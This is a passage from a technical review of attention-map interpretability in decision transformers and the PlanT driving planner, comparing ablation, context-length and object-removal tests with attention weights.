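Selecting good data before training can serve the same purpose as the return token. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a small feed-forward network on the best 10% of recorded episodes, using a version of the locomotion data where each episode's whole reward arrives at the end. The table compares this network with a decision transformer and with the same kind of network trained on every episode. It also includes Lawson and Qureshi's scores after attention was removed.

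| Controller, medium-expert data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 93.7 | 111.4 | 107.9 |
| Feed-forward network, best 10% of episodes | 93.0 | 111.5 | 109.2 |
| Feed-forward network, all episodes | 43.0 | 62.2 | 38.0 |
| Decision transformer with attention removed | 41.5 | 74.1 | 86.9 |

An imitator that saw only the current state matched the decision transformer when it was trained on good episodes selected in advance. On HalfCheetah, the decision transformer with attention removed scored nearly the same as a state-only imitator trained on all episodes without a return. On Walker, it scored more than twice as high as that imitator, so removing attention does not simply turn a decision transformer into a state-only imitator of the mixed data.

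All of these comparisons involve retraining, so they show what a controller can learn without the return, but not what an already trained controller used it for. Some evidence suggests that trained controllers used it very little. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) varied the target return for several kinds of decision transformer and found that HalfCheetah's performance hardly changed. This conflicts with an earlier report by Chen, Lu and colleagues that HalfCheetah's returns followed the target almost perfectly. Tanaka and colleagues found that a decision transformer controlling Ant, another simulated body, missed its target returns by a wide margin.

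Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the first layer's low attention weights on the return tokens. Low weights alone are weak evidence, since a small weight can multiply a large value. Their measured returns are better evidence. If a controller barely responds to its target, removing the target should not halve its score.

Another explanation is that recent history lets a transformer identify which policy produced the actions, as Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest. In mixed data, the last twenty steps are probably enough to do this, because an expert runs differently from a mediocre policy. A controller that has started well would then keep imitating the expert because its own history looks like the expert's, even if someone changed the target. The history also reaches the action only through attention, so removing all attention cannot separate the two explanations.

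Masking only the return tokens in a trained controller, and then only the older states and actions, would help separate their effects. A design by Wang and colleagues allows another test, because it leaves the return-to-go out of the transformer and uses it afterwards to adjust the vector that determines the action. Removing attention from this controller should do little harm if the return explains the losses on mixed data, but should still do harm if the history explains them.

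### Why Hopper is different

The return-to-go cannot be the main reason for Hopper's losses, since those losses were no larger on mixed data than on data from a single policy. Hopper may need information from earlier steps. It may also be less tolerant of small errors because it balances on one leg and a fall ends its episode, although a fall ends Walker's episodes too.

Alternatively, attention may add nearly the same vector at every step, and the later layers may have come to depend on it. Removing attention would then hurt performance even though past readings didn't matter. To test this, one could replace each attention block's output with its average over normal operation instead of with zero.

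In one of Lawson and Qureshi's merging experiments, averaging the attention parameters of the Hopper and HalfCheetah experts left Hopper with 79% of its original score. When they froze the averaged attention and trained the other parameters further, Hopper returned to 101%, which suggests that the drop came partly from incompatibility between layers. Hopper's own attention parameters still made up half of the average, so this does not show that Hopper could manage without attention.

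Hopper's dependence on attention doesn't show that its attention map is a faithful explanation. The tests changed the query and key matrices, which determine the map, together with the value and output matrices, which determine what information the tokens pass on. Changing either pair could have caused the drop in performance.

*Why Attention Fails* (2025) found that setting attention to zero in forecasting models slightly worsened their forecasts on an electricity and a traffic dataset, but giving every token equal weight did not. The models benefited from combining tokens but did not need weights that varied with the input. The same test on Hopper would keep the value and output matrices and give every token equal weight. If the score held, the controller would depend on attention but not on the pattern in the attention map.

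The swaps caused almost no loss of performance on HalfCheetah and Walker but a larger loss on Hopper, which later work has sometimes overlooked. For example, *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which replaces attention with a filter over neighbouring tokens, cites the swaps as causing almost no loss, without excepting Hopper.

### Removal as a first check

The HalfCheetah controller trained on expert data scores 90.1 with no attention. When attention is present, the controller produces an attention map at every step, and the weights sum to one whether or not the rest of the network uses the result. A bright band in the map at one point in the stride therefore cannot explain why the controller runs well.

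Removing attention is therefore a good first check on any map, before more detailed tests of individual tokens or heads. It needs no retraining and no search for alternative weights. An engineer could do it as follows:

1. Disable every attention block at once, since the remaining blocks might compensate if only one were missing.
2. Run the controller from the same starting conditions with and without attention, and compare its performance.
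3. Feed both versions the same recorded histories and compare their actions, using a tolerance suited to the plant.

If removing attention changes neither performance nor actions, the attention map explains neither. If only the actions change, the map might help explain individual movements but not why the controller succeeds. If performance falls, the controller depends on something in its attention layers, and the map might show what that is.

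Lawson and Qureshi did not carry out the third step. HalfCheetah could have run with a different gait and still scored 90, so their results do not show that attention had no influence on its actions. Lawson and Qureshi also do not report how much scores in the removal test vary between training runs, so differences as small as 40.4 against 40.8 cannot be interpreted. Another Hopper controller might depend on attention more or less than this one did.

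The check also applies only to the conditions tested. A controller that doesn't use its history while every sensor works might use it when a sensor fails. Anyone who wants to interpret attention maps from runs with faults would have to repeat the check with simulated faults.

### Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network

Researchers can also show that a task doesn't need attention by training a different network from the start. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. The inputs were still returns, states and actions.

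They tested both on pendulums that the controller had to hold upright or swing up from below. One was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a free-swinging pendulum at its end. They used a simulated version and a real one. The table gives average returns after training on expert data, where higher is better. The feed-forward network receives only the current state.

| Task | Expert data | Decision transformer | LSTM | Feed-forward |
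|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum, hold upright | 1000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| Simple pendulum, swing up | −208 | −761 | −253 | −236 |
| Simulated Furuta, hold upright | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
| Simulated Furuta, swing up | 2.93 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Real Furuta, hold upright | 5.95 | 0.38 | 5.98 | 5.96 |
| Real Furuta, swing up | 2.93 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The LSTM beat the decision transformer on every task, and the transformer took about twice as long to compute an action. Changing the target return had no visible effect on either network, which again suggests that a return token can be in the input without having much influence on the controller.

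These results show that the tasks do not require attention, but not whether the trained decision transformers relied on it, because the LSTM is a separate network that learned its own solution. Siebenborn and colleagues used the default settings of the original decision transformer code, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Removing attention from the failing controllers would have shown whether it contributed to the failures, but they did not test this.

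### Partial removal in larger robot controllers

Removing all attention from recent robot policies, which are far larger than Lawson and Qureshi's controllers, would usually be uninformative. In many of them, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate network called the action expert generates the movements. The action expert receives information about the images and instruction through attention, so without it the network would have no information about what to pick up. Researchers can still remove some of these attention connections.

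*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports such a test on MolmoBot, whose action expert reads from the vision-language model at 36 layers. The researchers first used activation patching to find which of these connections mattered. They recorded the information passing through one connection when the robot was to reach for another object in a different location, then inserted it into the original run. Patching layer 24 moved the planned path more than halfway towards the other object. Patching most other layers individually had little effect.

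A version trained with only the connections at layers 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model. Cutting the existing model down to a single connection and training it further gave a success rate of 44.5% with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12.

Because these versions had further training, they show which connections a policy can do without, not which ones the original used. The patching results are better evidence about the original, and they suggest that most of its 36 attention maps, probably including the one from layer 12, reveal little about where the arm was going.

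The same researchers also kept only 3 of the 18 layers of attention between the action expert and the vision-language model in π0.5, a policy controlling a real robot. The restricted policy completed 67 of 100 trials, against 64 for the original, a difference well within chance. But the typical duration of a successful trial fell from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds. Faster computation did not account for this, so the robot must have been carrying out the tasks differently, even though its success rate barely changed.

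## Attention spread over history that the task does not need

Simulated locomotion is usually a Markovian task, meaning that the current state contains all the information needed to choose the best action. The attention map of a decision transformer trained on such a task often still shows weight on every step in the window.

Kim and colleagues plotted the first-layer attention of a decision transformer trained on Hopper's medium data, with a context of 20 steps, or 59 tokens. Each token spread its attention over all the tokens the causal mask allowed, though return tokens received less than states and actions. The latest state token, from which the model predicts the action, drew on all 20 steps.

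Kim and colleagues consider attention spread over the history inconsistent with the theory of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, older states add no information about the next state once the latest one is known, and the influence of the distant past soon fades. But this theory describes how states follow one another, and the network learns to predict recorded actions. It needs no earlier steps if the policy that produced the data depended only on the current state, but if several policies produced the data, older steps can help predict the action even though the task is Markovian.

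### Attention weights learned as fixed numbers

Kim and colleagues then removed the query and key matrices and trained the attention weights directly, as one table used for every input. The trained table was nearly diagonal, so each token drew mainly on the few tokens just before it. This controller also scored far higher than the original. They concluded that the spread-out map is an artefact of computing the weights from queries and keys.

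The experiment shows that a Hopper controller can do well without broad attention. But changing how the attention weights are learned also changes everything else the network learns, so we can't infer from this result what broad attention did in the original controller.

The softmax formula suggests how attention could stay spread over history that the task does not need, although Kim and colleagues did not test this. An untrained network usually has small query and key matrices, so all its scores are close to zero and each of the 59 tokens gets about 1.7% of the attention. To give one token 95%, training has to raise its score about 7 units above all the others, which happens only if it reduces the prediction error. If the later layers can already predict well from an even average of the history, sharpening the weights would reduce the error little. By contrast, a directly learned table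 that starts near zero has large entries only where training put them.

The result led to Decision ConvFormer, which replaces attention with filters that combine each token with the five before it. On medium data it scored 92.5 on Hopper, against 68.4 for the decision transformer. The gains on Walker (79.2 against 75.5) and HalfCheetah (43.0 against 42.6) were much smaller.

### Shorter contexts

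Kim and colleagues trained decision transformers with different context lengths and found that shorter windows lowered the scores on two of the three bodies. If broad attention were merely a distraction, a shorter window should have raised the scores or left them unchanged. The scores are averages over the medium dataset and the medium-replay dataset, which contains everything an agent recorded while learning to reach the medium level.

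| Body | 20 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps | Decision ConvFormer, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Walker | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reports that history beyond the current step did not help on average across locomotion tasks, but that average combines opposite trends. On Hopper's medium data, the score rose unevenly from 67.6 with 10 steps to 85.5 with 60. On Walker's medium-replay data, it fell from 69.7 with 10 steps to 63.5 with 70. HalfCheetah's score on medium data hardly changed.

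The best evidence against concluding from these results that Hopper needs its history comes from Takagi (2022). *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* trained Hopper controllers on a single time step. A network that started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 83.7. The same kind of network with random starting weights scored −0.2, no better than random moves. With 20 time steps, the network that started from GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the one with random starting weights scored 67.7.

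Takagi used only one random seed, so the difference between 83.7 and 79.5 means little. But the controller that started from GPT-2 received only the current state and the target return, and it still scored higher than decision transformers usually do with 20 steps. One step therefore contained enough information, and the other network failed because it did not learn to use it.

A longer window can help a network learn even if the extra history is useless. The network is trained to predict the action at every step in the window, so a longer window provides more predictions per update. Kim and colleagues used 64 windows per update for Decision ConvFormer. With that number, 20-step windows give 1,280 predictions and 2-step windows give 128.

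Decision ConvFormer lets us separate this effect from memory because its filters have a fixed reach. Each of its three layers reaches back 5 tokens, so an action can depend on at most 16 tokens, and an 8-step window already holds 23. The tokens added by extending the window to 20 steps therefore can't affect the choice of action. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that this extension raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 92.5 to 94.2. With shorter filters, which limit the action to 7 tokens, the score rose from 83.5 to 90.1. Unless these differences are due to chance, the longer windows raised the scores through their effect on training.

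The same could be true of the decision transformer. One could test this by training it on 20-step windows with the attention masked so that each token attends only to its own time step. This would remove the history but keep the number of predictions the same. If the score on Hopper did not drop, the lower scores with shorter contexts would not be evidence of memory.

### History that reveals the policy

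The original decision transformer experiments of 2021 found much larger drops in score on Atari video games. The table gives scores for the usual context (50 steps for Pong and 30 for the other games) and for a single step, scaled so that a professional player scores 100.

| Game | Usual context | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

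Each observation already contained four successive frames, so a single step showed which way the ball was moving. The researchers thought that the context might simply improve training, which would fit the explanation above. They also suggested that history reveals which policy produced the actions. This could apply here too, because the data came from an agent that was still learning and so mixed the behaviour of many policies.

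This hypothesis has an interesting consequence for attention maps. Suppose the data come equally from an expert policy $E$ and a medium policy $M$, and that each bases its actions only on the current state. After a history $h$ of states and actions, the odds that the expert is acting are

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid h)}{P(M\mid h)} = \sum_{i<t} \log\frac{\pi_E(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_M(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where $\pi_E(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Every past step adds a term of the same form, and a term's age makes no difference. An attention head that gave all past steps equal weight could therefore collect exactly the evidence the controller needs. In this case, a spread-out map would show real and sensible use of history in a Markovian task.

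A test that removes one step at a time could also easily miss this use. In the earlier torque example, the expert applies 0.8 and the medium policy 0.2, so a controller without history predicts 0.5. If each past step favours the expert by odds of 1.2 to 1, 19 steps give combined odds of about 32 to 1 and a prediction of 0.782. Removing any one step lowers the prediction only to 0.778.

The hypothesis cannot explain the spread-out map on Hopper's medium data, because a single policy produced those data. It also does not mean that Atari controllers need long histories. Kim and colleagues found that Decision ConvFormer with 8 steps scored 106.5 on Pong and 352.7 on Breakout, against 105.6 and 242.4 for a decision transformer with the longer contexts. Adding one attention layer on top of the filters and using the longer contexts raised the average over eight games from 86.2 to 94.7, so distant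 steps may help somewhat.

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) lets the controller choose between 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of history while it runs. In two simulated mazes, it used several of these lengths rather than always the shortest. But its rule keeps a long history whenever that history passes a reliability check, so the result shows how often long histories passed, which may be more often than the controller needed them.

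### Redundant return tokens

A decision transformer can probably ignore its older return tokens, because the only information they add to the latest target return is about past rewards.

Wang and colleagues base their case against these tokens on the belief state, the standard estimate of a hidden state, which gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b_t(s)$. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o$, the update is

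$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o\mid s', a_t)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving from one state to another and $O$ is the probability of the observation. In the standard theory, the belief state includes everything in the history that matters for the best action, and its update contains no reward.

A decision transformer imitates recorded actions, which may not be the best ones, so past rewards could still help it identify the policy that produced the data. In the locomotion tasks, however, the reward depends on the state and action. The network could compute past rewards from the past states and actions in its input, so the older return tokens are redundant for this purpose too.

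Wang and colleagues tested this by masking every return token except the latest. They also tested their new design, which keeps returns out of the transformer and uses only the latest return to rescale and shift the final vector. The table compares the scores.

| Body and data | Decision transformer | Older returns masked | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
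| Walker, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |

Masking changed the scores by −0.7 to +1.5 points, with an average change of +0.4. This supports the claim that the older return tokens are redundant, but not Wang and colleagues' further claim that these tokens noticeably harm performance.

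The test's implications for attention depend on whether they retrained the masked models, which they do not state. They probably did, since they describe the masked model as a variant of the architecture. If so, the result shows that a controller can learn to do without the older returns. If they instead masked these tokens in models already trained with them, the result would show that those models hardly used the older returns, and that any attention on them was misleading.

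If the mask still let each state read the return token from its own time step, older returns could reach the latest state indirectly, through the older states.

### Tidier attention and better scores

Wang and colleagues attribute their new design's gains to its attention. They averaged the attention maps over the first 1,000 steps in Hopper and HalfCheetah. The decision transformer's attention was scattered, while the new design's was closer to the diagonal. They infer that removing the redundant returns lets the network allocate its attention more efficiently.

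The paper's own results suggest that the redundant tokens were not the main problem. The new design gained 7.7 points on average, about 20 times as much as masking those tokens did. The paper shows no attention maps for the masked models. If those maps were also tidy, tidy attention would not be enough to raise the score.

Changing only the part of the network that applies the return also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues added a second layer to this part, the score on Hopper's medium data fell from 99.4 to 90.3. The transformer's input was the same in both versions, so redundant tokens cannot explain the drop. How the return reaches the action may therefore matter more than the layout of the attention map. In the usual design, the return token shares attention with dozens of others, whereas in the new one the return acts directly on the final vector.

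HalfCheetah is another problem for the explanation, because its attention map also became tidier but its score on medium data rose by only 0.5. Kim and colleagues report that HalfCheetah averaged 39.5 on medium and medium-replay data without an attention module, compared with 39.8 for the full decision transformer. Attention contributes so little on this task that better use of it can hardly explain large gains.

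*DT-JEPA* (2026) similarly treats a concentrated diagonal in the attention map as a sign that a controller has identified the relevant history. It compares four controllers on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data. Two of them received the same return, and the one that received it through layer normalisation had more local attention than the one that received it as tokens. So the map can change with how the return enters the network, even if the task and the information are the same.

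### Attention patterns inherited from text

An attention map can also reflect what a network learned before it was trained on control data. In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied decision transformers initialized with GPT-2's weights. They found heads that give nearly all their attention to the latest token, and called them Markov heads.

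Markov heads are defined using the product of a head's query and key matrices, $A = W^Q (W^K)^\top$. Up to a scaling factor, the head's score for token $i$ reading token $j$ is $x_i A x_j^\top$. A head is a Markov head if every diagonal entry of $A$ is positive and the average diagonal entry is more than 8 times the average absolute value of the off-diagonal entries. The threshold of 8 is largely a convention, since the argument for it assumes that the off-diagonal entries average about 1, whereas Zhao and colleagues report an average of around 0.01.

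To see why such a head focuses on the latest token, suppose the token vectors have independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i A x_i^\top] = \sum_k A_{kk}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_i A x_j^\top] = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

A large positive diagonal therefore gives each token a high score with itself and an average score of zero with any other token. When the controller chooses an action, the latest token is the current state, so the head attends to the current state regardless of what its values mean.

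Three of the twelve heads in the first layer met the definition. To measure each head's importance, Zhao and colleagues set its output to zero and computed how far the predicted action moved. The Markov heads had the largest effects on Hopper. But a head that reads the current state passes on information that the residual connection also carries, so its importance is not evidence that the controller uses history.

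The same three heads still met the definition after 100,000 updates of fine-tuning on Hopper. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a Markov head stays one for a limited number of updates. They estimate that limit from the nominal learning rate, but the Adam optimiser rescales gradients and can take much larger steps. The measurement is therefore better evidence than the theorem, and neither justifies their statement that fine-tuning can never change these heads.

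Starting from GPT-2 improved performance in locomotion but worsened it in mazes, where the agent sees its own position and the goal but not the walls. Maze results in the table are steps to the goal, so lower is better.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Started from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (score) | 67.4 | 77.9 |
| Walker, medium (score) | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Medium maze (steps) | 158.7 | 188.0 |
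| Large maze (steps) | 195.3 | 257.3 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor maze results to the Markov heads, which remained important there although the agent needed its history. To test this, they added a small network that learns how much weight to give each head and retrained the controllers. With a context of 50 steps, the three Markov heads together received 17% of the weight in the large maze and 44% on Hopper, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The retrained agent reached the goal of the large maze in 203 steps. When a penalty during training reduced the Markov heads' share on Hopper from 49% to 18%, the score fell from 77.4 to 70.8.

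These results fit the explanation, though a head's attention weights don't measure the size of its output. Pretraining on text doesn't always produce Markov heads. Zhao and colleagues found none in GPT-J, another language model, or in the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Controllers initialized from these models scored 71.6 and 66.9 on Hopper's medium data.

The Markov head already had its attention pattern before fine-tuning on the Hopper data, when the encodings of states, actions and returns were still random. Its map therefore does not show that the controller learned from those data that only the current state matters. Takagi similarly found that how far back GPT-2's layers attended hardly changed early in fine-tuning, except in one or two of the first layers. Zhao and colleagues report that decision transformers trained from scratch also come to focus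 on nearby positions, but only after more training. A map is easier to interpret alongside the same map from the network before it was trained on the task.

### Testing what the older steps contribute

A spread-out attention map could mean that the controller uses its history, that it has several copies of the same information, or that nothing in training pushed the weights to concentrate on fewer steps. To tell these apart, one can keep the current state and the target return fixed, change the older steps, and check whether the action changes. The table shows the expected results, assuming that when a past event matters, the replacement history contains a different event in its place.

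| What the older steps contribute | New history, same policy | New history, different policy | One old step replaced | All old steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| A nearly constant vector that later layers expect | Little change | Little change | Little change | Change |
| Evidence about which policy to imitate | Little change | Change | Little change | Change |
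| One past event | Change | Change | Change at that step | Change |
| Several copies of a past event | Change | Change | Little change | Change |

The simplest of these tests, deleting the history, cannot tell the last four cases apart. Replacing one step at a time cannot tell the first three apart, and it could also miss an event that appears in several copies.

The closest experiment to this test is by Kim and colleagues, on Hopper's medium data. They took trained controllers and set one type of input at a time to zero across the window, leaving the current state intact. Zeroing the returns, the older states or the actions reduced the decision transformer's score only slightly. The older states mattered a little more than the others, but far less than one might expect from attention spread over all 20 steps.

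For Decision ConvFormer, by contrast, zeroing past actions had no effect, but zeroing either the returns or the older states cut the score by more than 40%. The controller with the shorter reach therefore depended more on its recent past than the one whose attention covered the whole window. How widely a controller's pattern spreads does not indicate whether it uses history.

Kim and colleagues zeroed only one type of token at a time, so the decision transformer could have recovered some of the missing information from the other two. When Lawson and Qureshi removed all attention from a Hopper controller, its score fell by about a third, so its attention layers did contribute to performance. Both findings could hold if the types of token duplicate one another, or if attention mainly supplies a nearly constant vector. Zeroing all the older inputs together, and then replacing them with inputs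 from another stretch of ordinary running, would help distinguish these explanations.

For HalfCheetah on medium data, the evidence suggests that the spread of attention is a by-product of training, since neither shortening the context nor removing attention made much difference. For Hopper, the attention map greatly overstates how much the controller relies on any one type of older input, but nobody has measured how much it relies on the history as a whole. It is most plausible that controllers use the history on Atari, where many policies produced the data. But the Atari comparison between long and short contexts used separately trained models, so it cannot show what any one model used.

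Replacing Hopper's history, like editing an old pressure reading, can create a sequence that could never occur, and the action may change for that reason alone. Taking the replacement from a recording that passes through nearly the same state can reduce this problem.

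## A driving planner tested by removing vehicles one at a time

Removing one car from a traffic scene usually leaves a realistic scene, while removing a reading from a sensor history does not always leave a realistic history. Removal tests therefore suit driving planners that give each vehicle its own token, such as PlanT. Researchers have compared PlanT's attention weights with the needs of a rule-based driver and with human judgement. In November 2026, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the attention weights of its successor, PlanT 2.0, with how the planner's output changed when a vehicle was removed.

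### The filtered driving score

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained the original *PlanT* model to imitate a rule-based expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model receives no history. Each input token represents either a vehicle within 30 metres, described by its speed, position, heading, length and width, or one of two boxes that mark the route ahead. A learned summary token gathers information from the others, and a small recurrent network turns that token's final vector into the car's next four planned positions.

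PlanT's summary token starts with the same vector in every scene, so information about other vehicles can reach the plan only through attention. In the usual decision transformer, the current state can also travel along the residual path. This difference makes PlanT a favourable case for using attention maps as explanations.

Renz and colleagues summed the attention from the summary token to each vehicle across all heads and layers, and took the vehicle with the highest total as the most relevant. To test this choice, they let the expert drive while seeing only that vehicle, which PlanT reselected at every step. They compared the expert's driving score with its score when it could see every vehicle. The driving score rewards completing the route and penalises collisions and other infractions.

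They ran the same test with the nearest vehicle, and with vehicles chosen by PlanCNN, a convolutional network that receives the same information in image form. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they ranked its vehicles by how much deleting each one changed the planned positions.

| How the one visible vehicle was chosen | Share of the expert's normal score |
|---|---|
| PlanT, highest attention | 96.82% |
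| PlanCNN, largest effect when deleted | 82.83% |
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13% |

Choosing the nearest vehicle worked poorly, so the test is not trivial, and PlanT's attention must contain good information about which vehicle the expert needs to avoid. But the score does not depend on PlanT's own plan. If we replaced its final network with one that always planned to drive straight ahead, the attention weights and the 96.82% score would stay the same.

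The result also depends on the expert, which brakes for one vehicle at a time and so usually needs to see only the right one. PlanT had also learned to drive from this expert. The filtered score measures how well a different system does with PlanT's attention weights, as did the guide test that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran on text classifiers.

The comparison with PlanCNN changes both the planner and the way of ranking vehicles. Renz and colleagues could also have ranked PlanT's vehicles by deletion to test whether its attention agreed with its own behaviour. They do report one kind of failure, in which PlanT sometimes gave its highest attention to a car close behind and missed the one that mattered.

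### Human labels and recorded traffic

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They showed licensed US drivers 409 short overhead videos of simulated traffic. The drivers marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car at the end of the video. PlanT's attention matched the drivers' choices with an average precision of 0.572, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking by distance alone, which had failed the expert, scored 0.630.

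Gupta and colleagues also ranked vehicles by how much removing each one changed the path planned by another driving system, LAV. This ranking scored only 0.466. The drivers weren't judging what LAV depended on, so the low score is not evidence that removal misjudged it. A car waiting at a side road may have no effect on the current plan, but a sensible driver would still watch it. Adding checks for collisions that might follow if a vehicle suddenly braked, sped up or changed lanes raised the score to 0.710.

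An earlier test came closer to measuring dependence. In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) tested a model that had been trained on recorded real driving to predict the path of the car carrying the sensors. In 2,000 scenes, they removed the vehicle or other road user with the highest attention score and measured how far the predicted path moved. The correlation between the score and the distance moved was 0.477. It fell to 0.341 when they instead removed the road user with the second-highest score, and to 0.211 for the third.

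Hazard and colleagues conclude that attention is a good indicator of importance, but a correlation of 0.477 accounts for about 23% of the variation. Their score was the length of the vector that the model passes from one road user to another, so it included content as well as attention weight. The correlations also compare one scene with another, so they don't show that the highest-scoring road user within a scene was the one that mattered most.

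### Measuring what changes the plan

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extends the planner to pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and roadworks, and increases its range to 100 metres ahead. It also replaces the summary token with one learned token for each point of the plan. Eight tokens are for waypoints a quarter of a second apart, and the distance between the third and fourth waypoints sets the speed. Another 20 are for path points a metre apart, which set the steering.

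Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran PlanT 2.0 on more than 80,000 simulated scenes. In each scene they removed every object in turn, recomputed the plan and defined the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}} - v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\; \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned speed with all objects present, $v_o$ is the planned speed without object $o$, and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. If removing a slow car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, its relevance is 1.5. If removing a parked car changes the speed by 1 m/s and the path by 0.6 metres, its relevance is 0.5 and it counts as irrelevant.

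The two denominators are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 encodes each position in its input list differently, so reordering the same objects can change the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile of the changes.

### Turning attention into a selection

The study compared vehicle removal with three attention scores. The last-layer score averages the eight heads of the final layer. The sum score, which follows Renz and colleagues, adds the weights of all 64 heads. The third score is attention rollout. Each score totals the attention an object receives from the two waypoint tokens that set the speed and from the 20 path tokens.

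Path tokens therefore supply 20 of the 22 terms, although an object is relevant if it affects either speed or path. Suppose both waypoint tokens give a braking car a weight of 0.30 and each path token gives it 0.02, for a total of 1.0. A parked car that gets 0.05 from every token totals 1.1 and ranks higher, even though the waypoint tokens, which set the speed, give the braking car six times as much weight. Separate rankings for speed and path would avoid this problem.

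To decide how many objects to select, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranked them by score and divided each score by the next lower score. They selected every object down to and including the first one whose ratio exceeded a threshold β. With scores of 0.40, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.10, the ratios are 1.11, 3.0 and 1.2. A threshold of 1.1 selects only the top object, while a threshold of 2.0 selects the top two.

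Raising the threshold therefore doesn't shorten the selection in a given scene, unless no ratio is high enough and the method selects nothing. A high threshold is stricter because it requires a clear drop in attention before the method selects anything.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant objects that a method selects, and precision is the share of its selected objects that are relevant. The last-layer score had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Rollout had higher precision than the sum score but lower recall. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this difference to rollout multiplying the layers, which favours objects that get high attention in many of them, while the sum score adds, which lets an object score well because of a few heads.

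The last layer's poor result is unsurprising in an eight-layer network, because earlier layers have already mixed the vehicles' vectors. Hazard and colleagues found that the last layer did about as well as an average over layers, but their model had only two attention layers.

The table shows the sum score's results. Recall was measured at a threshold of 1.1 and precision at a threshold of 2.0, where each was highest overall, so no single threshold achieves both sets of figures.

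| Measure | Straight, one lane each way | Straight, several lanes | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

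The recall of 98.3% on single-lane straights is less impressive than it sounds because there are few vehicles to choose from. Suppose 1,000 scenes each have a car ahead, and that car affects the plan in 280 of them. A rule that always selects the car ahead would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 28%. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do not report results for such a rule, so we can't tell whether attention provided any information beyond which car was in front.

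The recall of about 48% in scenes with two relevant objects may understate how well attention identified them. If the method had selected exactly one object in each of these scenes, its recall could not have exceeded 50%, and a recall of 48.6% would mean the selected object was relevant 97% of the time. At a threshold of 1.1, a small gap between the top two scores ends the selection, so the second relevant vehicle may often have ranked just below the selected one. Selecting the two highest-scoring objects in each of these scenes would show whether it did.

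The two illustrations show different errors. In one, slower cars block both lanes ahead, but attention selects only the car in the planner's own lane, which could be due to the cut-off. In the other, attention ranks the cars wrongly, selecting one directly ahead that is already leaving an intersection and missing one that is crossing the planned path.

For scenes where all three scores identified every relevant object, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared the average gap between relevant and irrelevant objects. At the 95th percentile, the ratio between the two groups was about ten times larger for removal effects than for attention. Part of this difference arises because removal effects were used to define the groups.

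### The vehicle ahead

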